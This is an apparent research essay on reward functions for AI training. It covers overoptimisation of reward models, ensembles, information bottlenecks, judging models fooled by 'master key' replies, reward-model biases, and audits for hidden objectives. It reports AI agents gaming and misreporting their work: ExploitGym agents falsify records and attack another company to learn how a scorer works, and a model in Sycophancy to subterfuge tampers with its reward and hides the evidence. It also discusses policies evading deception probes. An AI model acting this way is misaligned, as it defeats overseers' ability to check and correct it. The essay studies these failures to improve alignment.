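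Adding criteria of the same kind is worthwhile because it can raise the chance of detecting lies. But it leaves the rule's form unchanged, and a more capable policy may improve at hiding its lies faster than developers improve at catching them. The ExploitGym agents' attempts to falsify their records show the same incentive.

Byrnes suggests basing the reward partly on a model's internal activity. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so that reasoning seems easy to use for this. OpenAI found that its agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. But penalizing dishonest reasoning would also reward a model for hiding it. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning.

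Byrnes's argument is mostly about future agents that learn nearly everything from rewards. He accepts that a current language model's kindness is usually not faked, because the model takes most of its habits from human writing. That reassurance weakens as more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that stop growing

Unlike all these rewards, many innate drives have a set point, a level at which the animal has had enough. The simple hunger rule, for example, gives no reward once the energy deficit is gone. This difference is unrelated to the number of terms in the reward.

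In 2014, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin extended this idea to several needs at once. If hᵢ is the current level of need i and hᵢ* is its set point, the animal's total drive is

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

and the reward for any event is

reward = D before − D after

The constants n and m control how steeply the drive rises as the body gets further from its set points. If n = 4 and m = 2, a mouse that is 3 units short of energy but at its set point for everything else has a drive of 9. If it eats four meals of one unit each, the rewards are 5, 3, 1 and −1. The last meal is unpleasant because it takes the mouse past its set point for energy.

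Now suppose the mouse is also 4 units short of water. A unit of food brings a reward of about 1.9, while a unit of water brings about 5.6. The mouse therefore meets its greatest need first, without a separate rule about priorities.

It is also hard for an agent to accumulate this kind of reward by repeating a cycle. If later rewards aren't discounted, a cycle that returns the body to its starting state earns nothing in total, because the agent loses as much reward by getting hungry again as it gained by eating. The boat in OpenAI's racing game, by contrast, collected new points on every lap of the lagoon.

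Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover set points, because it assumes that the reward always rises with the features it includes. If the video site's reward stopped rising at a watch time of 3, the agent would have no reason to take more space from well-being, even though the reward doesn't include well-being. But the designer would have to choose the set point well, because with a set point of 3.99, well-being would still fall to −3.2.

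A set point removes one motive for using up what the reward ignores, but it doesn't make an agent protect those things. The agent may also keep working after it reaches the set point, because it can always try to become more certain of staying there. A mouse with a full stomach can still hoard seeds, and a capable AI system might hoard money or computing power for the same reason.

In 2024, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues published benchmarks built around these ideas, using simple simulated worlds in which agents have to keep some quantities near a target, balance several goals and share resources. In 2025 they tested language models on simplified, text-only versions. The models often understood the task and began well, but in longer runs some of them started to maximise a quantity they were supposed to keep steady, or pursued one goal and neglected the others. Describing a set point to a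 model therefore doesn't ensure that the model will keep to it. The tests don't show what would happen if developers trained a model on rewards with set points.

### More terms or a better shape

Adding terms to the video site's reward or giving it a better shape would fix it. Adding well-being as a second term would lead the agent to a level of 3 for each feature. A set point of 3 for watch time alone would have the same result, provided the agent didn't waste the remaining space.

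Adding a term to the reward protects only what the designer remembered to include, whereas limiting each term also reduces the pressure on everything else. Suppose nobody thought to include the accuracy of the site's news. An agent rewarded for ever more watch time and well-being would sacrifice as much accuracy as it could to increase them. With suitable set points for both, it could reach its targets without giving up all of that accuracy.

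The shape of a reward also includes how its terms combine. In the bicarbonate example, the designer could correct the ranking without adding a criterion by making a safe dose a requirement, so that any answer without one scores zero. The dangerous answer would then fall from 0.32 to 0, below the short, safe answer, which would keep its 0.19.

The experiments with rubrics support adding terms up to a point. Telling the judging model what a good answer should contain helped a lot, but expanding the essential criteria to the full list helped only a little. Changing the order or combination of criteria brought gains at least comparable to those from the longer list, although the studies used different models and tests. None of the studies tried set points, so the case for them rests on theory and on evidence from animals. We can't tell from animals whether having many drives matters more than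 having drives that can be satisfied, because animals have both.

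## What happens when a richer reward model is optimised

A reward model that covers more of what people value can also make more kinds of error. If developers add a term for honesty, a network has to score answers for honesty, and training will push the policy towards answers that the network wrongly scores as honest. The argument for simple rewards works only if the harm from these errors outweighs the benefit of the extra term.

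### Value captured and error added

An invented example shows how to compare the cost with the benefit. Suppose the true value of a language model's answers has a variance of 1. A reward model captures a share c of this variance and misses the rest. Its scores also contain random error with variance e, unrelated to true value. We generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is known as best-of-n sampling. If everything follows a normal distribution, the chosen answer beats the average answer by

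true gain = c / √(c + e) × expected maximum of n standard normal draws

For n = 100, the expected maximum is about 2.5.

| Reward model | c | e | Score of the chosen answer | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.94 | 1.62 |
| Richer, fairly noisy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.07 | 1.84 |
| Richer, very noisy | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.63 | 1.56 |

The gap between the last two columns is the part of the winning score that comes from error. It roughly measures how much error a search through 100 answers can exploit, and it grows from about 0.3 for the simple model to about 2.1 for the very noisy one.

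The richer model and the simple one perform equally well when e is about 1.04, more than ten times the simple model's error variance. Ordinary random error is therefore a weak reason to keep reward models simple. This value of e is the same for every n, because n changes only the last factor in the formula. In this example, more searching always increases true value, although the score rises faster.

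*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a similar result. If a reward model's only fault is independent, normally distributed noise, true value can't fall as the score rises. True value did fall in the paper's experiments, so real reward models must have another kind of fault.

### When a few errors are enormous

A few errors may be far larger than the rest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an odd feature, for which the fairly noisy richer model adds a random bonus of between 100 and 10,000 points. The simple model ignores the feature. The table shows the true gain for searches of different sizes.

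| Answers to choose from | Simple model | Richer model without the flaw | Richer model with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 1.62 | 1.84 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 2.09 | 2.38 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 2.49 | 2.83 | 0.00 |

Among 10,000 answers, several will almost certainly have the feature. The answer with the largest bonus gets the highest score, but its true value is only average. Which reward model is better therefore depends on how many answers the policy searches. A test on a few hundred ordinary answers would probably miss the flaw.

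A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in a score is sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of true value, choosing answers above an ever higher score eventually brings no gain in true value.

They also prove that the usual safeguard can fail. Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from the original language model, and they measure the distance with a quantity called KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. If a policy behaves as before except that it gives one particular kind of answer a fraction α of the time, and the original model did so with a much smaller probability q, the divergence is roughly

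α × ln(α / q)

A penalty on divergence from the original model hardly discourages a policy from exploiting large reward errors, because the policy can diverge less and still gain the same reward when the error is larger. Suppose the original model gives an answer with a mistaken bonus of 1,000 once in a million times. A policy that gives such answers 1 percent of the time raises its average reward by 10, at a divergence of about 0.09. If the bonus is a million and the original model gives such answers once in a trillion times, the policy needs to give them only once in 100,000 times to get the same increase, and the divergence falls to about 0.0002.

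Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights. Most of the scores they sampled looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would give unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 and added less than 0.03 to the reward. The results for both models were therefore consistent with light tails, although a more capable policy might find answers that this search missed.

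Capping the score would prevent this kind of exploitation, because a rare answer could no longer raise the average much. It would not stop a policy from giving a flawed answer every time. The independence assumption is also doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, very long answers might both earn undeserved points and be worse.

### More parameters

People may call a reward model richer because it has more parameters, more training data or more criteria, and these changes affect exploitation differently. The evidence is most encouraging for adding parameters.

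Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure overoptimisation, or optimising a proxy so far that performance on the true goal stops improving or gets worse. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

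If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the policy improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that improvement. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and falls to zero by d = 5. Halving β doubles the peak gain to 2.5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

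Larger proxies had a smaller β, and in reinforcement learning their size hardly affected α. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, so the larger proxies probably handled unfamiliar answers better. Increasing the number of weights a thousandfold made these reward models more robust, which is direct evidence against the idea that a longer description makes a reward function easier to exploit.

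Small networks may be easier to exploit because they rely on cruder cues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It reports that smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. If judges prefer informative answers, and these tend to be long, a small network may learn little more than to prefer length. Its mistake would resemble that of the gull chicks that pecked at a striped red rod.

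The gold model limits how much we can conclude. It was a neural network of the same general design as the proxies, so imitating it might have been easier for a large proxy than imitating people. The experiment also couldn't detect cases where human judges prefer an answer that only looks good.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy with 6 billion weights didn't overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion. But they warned that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for policies that were. By July 2026, the agents in the ExploitGym tests were attacking another company to find out how a scorer worked. The result about larger policies may therefore not apply to current systems.

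### More comparisons

More data also helps, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved steadily after that, though they couldn't find a simple formula for the improvement.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a policy has a KL divergence of at most K, and its reward model learned from M comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

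√(the smaller of K and ln M)

The derivation resembles the best-of-n example. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If each answer's value is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so no policy can expect to do better than choosing the best of 2M answers. The expected value of that best answer grows only as the square root of the logarithm of M. If the formula held exactly and K were large enough, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would increase the gain by only 41 percent.

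To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and searched through up to 8,192 answers to each test question. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the highest gain, a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, and a straight line explained only 57 percent. The exact curve is therefore uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish.

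The formula also implies that developers should let the policy's distance from the original model grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimisation beyond that point can raise the score but can add little true value.

Fresh comparisons can be more useful than additional old ones, because judges then see the answers that the policy has started to produce. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model at regular intervals. If k rounds cover a total distance d, reinforcement learning gains an extra

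β × d × ln k

With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, one round gains about 5.4, and splitting the same distance into four rounds adds about 2.8. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same between rounds, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

### Several reward models at once

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. In the best-of-100 example, averaging five copies of the very noisy model would raise the gain from 1.56 to 2.11 if their errors were independent. If the copies shared half of their error variance, the gain would rise only to 1.77, and no number of copies could raise it above 1.84.

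In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In their main tests, the penalty was half the variance of the scores.

Suppose five models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give a second answer 1.5. If answers are ranked by average score, the first wins by 2 to 1.5. If they are ranked by lowest score, the second wins by 1.5 to 1. The second also wins if half the variance is subtracted from the average, because the first answer's variance of 4 reduces its total to 0, while the second answer stays at 1.5.

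As in Gao and colleagues' study, a larger reward model supplied the true scores. Coste and colleagues also made 25 percent of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human judges. With these noisy labels, the ensembles improved the final result of best-of-n sampling by up to about 75 percent over a single reward model. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty prevented overoptimisation, but using the plain average didn't. In reinforcement learning, the two methods that worked also needed a small penalty on KL divergence. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

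Experiments with human judgements were less encouraging. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each. In a summarisation task, best-of-n selection with a single reward model produced summaries that beat the original policy's 85.3 percent of the time. The figure was 87.3 percent for an ensemble of reward models made from the same language model, and 90 percent for an ensemble made from different ones. Differences from early in training therefore mattered more than differences added at the end.

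Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. In the human comparisons, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly 50 percent of answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was only for factual accuracy.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped least with the reward for accuracy. They suggest this was because every reward model favoured the same easy strategy of writing very little. A narrow criterion can therefore be easy to exploit even when its scorer works well. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution about ensembles. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, but the policy still follows any bias that the members share.

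### Limiting what a reward model can use

An ensemble adds networks, whereas an information bottleneck limits what a single network can respond to. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained reward models to maximise

information about the judges' choices − w × other information about the answer

where w sets how strictly the model must discard detail. In practice, one part of the network turns each answer into a list of numbers with random noise added, and another part calculates the reward from this list. Training penalises the list for carrying information. A detail such as an unusual phrase therefore survives only if it helps enough to predict what judges prefer.

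In simulations where a gold model gave the true score, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model eventually scored worse as training continued, while one trained on InfoRM kept improving, even with 25 percent of the labels wrong. In a test with reward models trained on real human comparisons, GPT-4 rated the InfoRM policy's answers to requests for help better than the ordinary policy's in 54.5 percent of cases, worse in 12.0 percent, and tied in the rest. Against a policy trained on an ensemble of reward models, the InfoRM policy won 43.1 percent of comparisons and lost 23.8 percent.

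Larger versions of InfoRM did better than smaller ones. This suggests that simplicity helped by limiting which features of an answer could affect its score, and that the network detecting those features didn't need to be small. InfoRM tests the argument for simple rewards more directly than the genomic bottleneck did, because the genomic bottleneck compressed the policy. But these bottlenecks don't show that a reward should have few criteria. If w is too high, the model loses information that people care about, and c falls along with e.

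A follow-up study, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), shows that compression isn't enough by itself. It used four language models and also compared InfoRM with an ordinary reward model that had a KL penalty. With Qwen2.5, InfoRM won 29.7 percent of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 37.8 percent.

The researchers had noticed that exploitative answers were usually outliers in InfoRM's compressed list of numbers, so they added a penalty for distance from ordinary answers. The distance is measured relative to how much ordinary answers vary in each direction. One unit counts as half a standard deviation in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but as ten where it is 0.1. With this penalty, InfoRM won 33.9 percent of the same comparisons and lost 27.1 percent. The compressed list was therefore most useful when it also helped detect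 suspect answers. GPT-4 both identified the exploitative answers and judged the results, so its preferences may have affected the findings.

### Rules and judging models

In some subjects, developers can avoid learned rewards. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero by rewarding only correct final answers and the requested format (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A program checked mathematical answers against known solutions and ran tests on code. The model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

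DeepSeek avoided neural reward models in this training because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models in response would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

The resulting model was weaker at writing and general questions, which have no answer key. DeepSeek therefore brought neural reward models back in a later stage of training R1 itself. It trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another for safety on 106,000 labelled examples. The pairs were chosen so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

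DeepSeek's choices are evidence for using simple rewards when a short rule captures nearly everything that matters. They don't show that a short rule would work for tactful advice. A rule can also check the answer exactly without checking how the policy obtained it, as ExploitGym's scorer did.

Judging models can recognise answers that a rule would miss, but some also mark replies as correct when they contain no real answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes such replies as "master keys". Examples include a lone colon and a phrase announcing that the solution will follow. Judging models were still more accurate overall than a rule-based checker for mathematics. As in the earlier example, a judge can have less error on ordinary answers and still have a flaw that a search will find.

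The researchers trained more robust judges by adding cut-off solutions to the training data and labelling them as wrong. Their largest judge resisted the master keys and agreed with the correct verdict 95.15 percent of the time on one public benchmark and 86.80 percent on another. So they didn't have to make the judge cruder to make it more robust. But the training covered a known type of trick, and a policy could find another.

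Adding criteria makes it more likely that at least one judge can be fooled, but reduces the reward for fooling just one. If 13 separate judges each have a 10 percent chance of having a master key, the chance that at least one has a master key is 75 percent. But if the criteria have equal weight, fooling one judge brings only a thirteenth of the maximum reward. If an answer has to pass every criterion to earn anything, fooling one judge brings nothing unless the answer also gets past the other 12. A single judge that gives an overall mark is less likely to have a master key than a set of 13, but fooling it brings the full reward.

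This protection depends on the judges having different weaknesses. If the same language model judges all 13 criteria, one master key might work on all of them. The gains from rubrics are real, but we can't infer from them how well a rubric would resist a policy that searched for such keys.

### Hacks that generalise

The remedies so far work best against mistakes peculiar to one reward model. In August 2026, Beren Millidge distinguished idiosyncratic hacks, which exploit such mistakes, from hacks that generalise. An idiosyncratic hack might be an odd sequence of moves that earns points in one video game. It resembles overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training data. A generalising hack is a strategy that earns the most reward across many tasks, such as breaking out of a test environment to find the answers. Millidge thinks the hacks now appearing in the most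 capable models are mostly ones that generalise.

This distinction helps explain when simplicity is useful. Compression and ensembles can remove an undeserved bonus for a strange phrase, because the phrase is only weakly related to quality and other reward models may not make the same error. They can't help if a stolen answer is right and every reward model scores it as right. Preventing the theft requires a richer reward, one that also depends on how the agent got the answer.

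Millidge also argues that the policy has more information to learn from than the reward model does. The policy can try as many answers as the developers' computers allow and receives a score for each, while the reward model learns what people actually want from a limited number of human labels. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, and each pair can supply at most one bit of information about which answer is better.

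The policy's advantage is smaller than it looks from the numbers, because a reward model can apply one label to many new cases. Millidge accepts that human labels may generalise further than the policy's scores, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Aouad and colleagues' formula still supports the core of the argument. Once the policy has learned all it can from the comparisons, more optimisation brings no further true gain.

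One response is to train the reward model against the policy, so that it improves as the policy does. Millidge suggests giving it an archive of past hacks and having it devise new tests for the policy's weak points. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The second network's training images are labelled as real or fake, but the reward model has no such label for a new strategy when nobody has decided whether it counts as cheating. The reward model could start penalising harmless answers, or it and the policy could settle on a strategy that scores well but that a person would reject.

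Millidge therefore expects adversarial training to help for a while, then fail once the policy is powerful enough. He would add random audits and have people make the final decision in difficult cases. He would also let an agent report that a task is impossible, and reward it for accurately predicting whether a reviewer will agree. Being able to report this would have given many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face an honest way to finish.

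The attack also shows that current rewards are far from any fundamental limit on information. As Millidge points out, an ordinary language model could have recognised that breaking into another company was wrong. The developers had that knowledge available, but the scorer didn't use it.

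## Whether anyone can tell what a reward model rewards

A richer reward model can also be harder to understand, and developers can't correct an error they don't know about. Three separate things can be hard to know about a reward function: its rule, the score it will give in a new case, and the goals an agent trained on it will have.

### Three kinds of opacity

The score in CoastRunners, the boat-racing game, was easy to understand in the first two ways. Anyone could read that it gave points for hitting targets, and anyone watching a run could add up the points. OpenAI still didn't foresee that the agent would circle in a lagoon, because that would have required finding the highest-scoring run among all the possible ones, which was the agent's task. Even the circling doesn't show what goal the agent had learned, since an agent whose goal was to hit targets and one whose goal was to turn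 in circles would act alike in the lagoon and differently in another game.

People can read a rubric's criteria, but a judging model has to apply them, and some judges have accepted a lone colon as a correct answer. Reading the criteria may not be enough to predict the ranking either. In the sodium bicarbonate example, only adding up the points showed that the answer with the dangerous dose would rank first.

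Nobody can find a neural reward model's scoring rule by reading its billions of weights. A developer can run the model on any answer and get the exact score immediately, but can't run it on every answer a policy might produce.

The hypothalamus is harder to inspect than a reward model, because scientists can't read its rules or feed it whatever inputs they like. Yet people predict one another's wants fairly well. Parents don't need neuroscience to expect a toddler to want sweet food and company, because they have met many other people with similar drives. Developers have no such experience with a new kind of AI.

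| Reward function | Can people read the rule? | Can they predict a new score? | Can they predict what a trained agent will want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line game reward | Yes | Yes, if they know what happened in the game | Only partly |
| Rubric with a judging model | The criteria, but not how the judge interprets them | Usually | Only partly |
| Neural reward model | No | Only by running it | Poorly |
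| Hypothalamus | No | Roughly, for familiar things such as food | Fairly well, from experience of other people |

### Searching for biases

Researchers can find out what a neural reward model favours by changing one feature of an answer and seeing how the score changes. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models do this. They studied a reward model from the company Skywork that ranked first on a leading benchmark at the time.

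One language model was given answers and their scores and proposed features that might raise the score. Other models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the score but made the answer worse according to a separate judging model. The search then continued with variations on the most promising features.

Of 17 candidate preferences, 10 held up on new questions. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about the assistant's political opinions. The search found it by varying an incorrect guess that the reward model rewarded spelling mistakes. Spelling mistakes lowered the score by 0.40 on average, but a later variation, extra spaces, raised it by 0.91.

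The reward model also scored answers about fictitious events 2.5 points higher on average when they included invented details, although the judge preferred those answers only 16 percent of the time. Other preferences depended on the topic. The reward model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of requests, so a general test would have missed that preference.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for known biases. The researchers took questions on which each model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. Several newer models also sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had tried to remove the known bias towards long answers and had apparently overcorrected.

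Researchers can't always remove a bias they have found. Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by deleting the pattern of internal activity that distinguished long answers from short ones. The same method failed for agreement with users, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

Scoring every possible answer to a question is feasible only if the answers are very short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer (a word or part of a word) to questions about values. Models with similar training objectives scored the answers substantially differently, and the wording of the question also affected the scores. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token answers, so this method can't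 cover much longer answers.

Reward models also inherit some preferences from the language models they are built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models and traced differences in their values to those original language models. They found the same patterns in the probabilities that the original models gave to different words. So a developer who read every comparison in the reward model's training data could still miss part of what it favours.

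Another approach is to train a language model to explain the scores. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested each explanation in two ways. If the explanation was that one answer beat another because it was friendlier, then making the losing answer friendlier should raise its score, and making the winning answer less friendly should lower its score. The best explainer passed both tests 48 percent of the time. Its explanations were still enough to predict which answer the reward model had preferred in 92 percent of cases, so an explanation can predict the winner without identifying why it won.

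Although the explanations were imperfect, He and colleagues used them to identify six likely biases, such as favouring answers that repeat the user's own details, and trained the reward models against those biases. One model's score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 77.8 percent, compared with 74.8 percent after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

### Splitting the score into named attributes

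Developers can also build a reward model whose score is a sum of named parts:

reward = w₁ × honesty + w₂ × clarity + w₃ × sycophancy + …

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its model Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored answers on each criterion and also ranked the answers by how well they followed the constitution. The researchers then found the weights for the criteria that best reproduced those rankings.

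They did this with three language models. With one of them, Gemma, the weight on sycophancy came out positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Because the mistake was a single number with the wrong sign, the researchers could change it. In an ordinary reward model, the mistake would have been spread over billions of weights.

They then used the corrected reward to choose the best answers from a fixed set and trained the language models to imitate those answers. Before the change, the models rated the same poem higher when a user said they liked it. A penalty on sycophancy greatly reduced this difference, and it also worked for arguments, which the researchers had left out of training.

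A limited list of attributes can also keep some biases out. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed most of this bias on to the policy. The split reward passed on much less, because its criterion for discrimination recorded whether gender changed a recommendation but not which gender benefited. This advantage comes from the choice of criteria rather than their small number.

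The split lets anyone see how much weight honesty gets, but "honesty" still means whatever a neural network scores as honest. Gaebler and colleagues note that even with a large penalty for sycophancy, the reward can favour the more sycophantic of two answers if the judge gives it the lower sycophancy score. Some attributes can't be scored from one answer alone. To detect sycophancy, their judge had to compare the answer with new ones the model gave when the user's opinion was left out of the request.

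Labels are even less certain when researchers add them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses one to trace each score to a small number of features, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. *SparseRM* (2025) examined the ten features most relevant to truthfulness in one model and found that four were directly about judging whether a statement is correct. The labels in its list range from "WRONG, untrue remarks" to "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling".

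Splitting a reward model's score into parts can also be misleading about causes, even when the parts add up correctly. Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models in *reward-lens*, one of which combines 19 named objectives. The score is an exact sum of contributions from the network's layers. Nadaf measured these contributions, then swapped each layer's activity between a good answer and a worse one to see how much the score changed. In one helpfulness example, the last layers contributed most but swapping them had almost no effect, while swapping part of the first layer changed the score by 30 points. The test used only one pair of answers for each quality, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but it does show why the contributions need to be checked by experiment.

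### Readable rewards with unexpected results

The results with the split reward are encouraging because changing a weight changed the policy's behaviour in the expected direction. But the policy only imitated answers from a fixed set and never searched for new ones that would score higher.

A readable change can have less predictable effects in reinforcement learning. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a simple penalty for length to a neural reward model's score:

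new reward = old reward − λ × number of tokens / 100

With λ at 4, the penalty subtracts 4 points for each extra 100 tokens. The policy's answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and the policy got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither problem appeared when the researchers trained the same policy without the penalty.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of expressed confidence. Longer answers tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.6. If both features follow a normal distribution and the KL penalty has a strength of 1, training changes average confidence by

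weight on confidence + (correlation × weight on length)

With the length bias in place, confidence rises by 1 − 0.6, or 0.4 standard deviations, because the reward for length offsets part of the increase. If a developer removes the length bias, confidence rises by a full standard deviation.

A test on a fixed set of answers would show that the reward for length was gone and the reward for confidence hadn't changed, so the correction would look like a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer in the set. Developers have to test the answers the newly trained policy produces, and look for several biases at once. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none had enough reported evidence to rule out these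 failures.

A policy can also apply what it learns to situations that its rewards never covered. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a language model on tasks that rewarded cheating, first by agreeing with a user's politics and later by falsifying a checklist. They then gave the model access to a version of its own training code. It altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the evidence in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried this in 100,000 trials. Tampering was rare, and the researchers had designed the tasks to encourage cheating, but nobody could have found the tampering by reading the rewards for the earlier tasks.

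### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a goal that was hard to discover. They first trained it on made-up documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases and trained it to conceal this. The model also exploited biases it had not been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently learned a general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

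Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, analysing the model's internal activity and trying to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, give success rates for two of the original methods. Information about the biases appeared in 1.2 percent of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4 percent when it continued a third-person description of the assistant. Neither method worked on the replica, which had received extra training in resisting questions about its objective.

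The researchers did find a feature inside the replica that became active when the replica exploited a bias, such as by recommending films for no reason. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. They don't know whether an auditor would have recognised the feature's importance.

Later evidence suggests this difficulty is common. Anthropic's *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped mainly with the easier cases. Tools that produced accurate evidence often didn't help the AI agents investigating the models, which sometimes failed to use a tool or misinterpreted its results.

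These audits examined policies. Reading the reward function more carefully couldn't have replaced them, because the same rewards could have produced a model with a list of separate habits. The researchers saw the difference between those habits and a general goal only when they tested biases they had never rewarded.

### Rewards that use an AI's internal states

If outward behaviour doesn't reveal a policy's goals, developers could reward or penalise its internal activity instead. For example, they could train a probe to detect deception and lower the reward whenever it does. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for understanding neural networks, argues more broadly in its essay *intentional design* for steering models during training instead of training them first and evaluating them afterwards.

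The main objection is that training would teach the policy to defeat the probe. A policy can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way that the probe misses, and both earn the same reward. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique", because developers would lose the tool they need to detect bad behaviour.

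In February 2026, Byrnes defended the idea under certain conditions in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He agrees that it is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, unless interpretability tools someday become so good that no problematic thought can escape detection. But he points out that human drives already respond to thoughts, as when someone feels bad about a distant friend's suffering.

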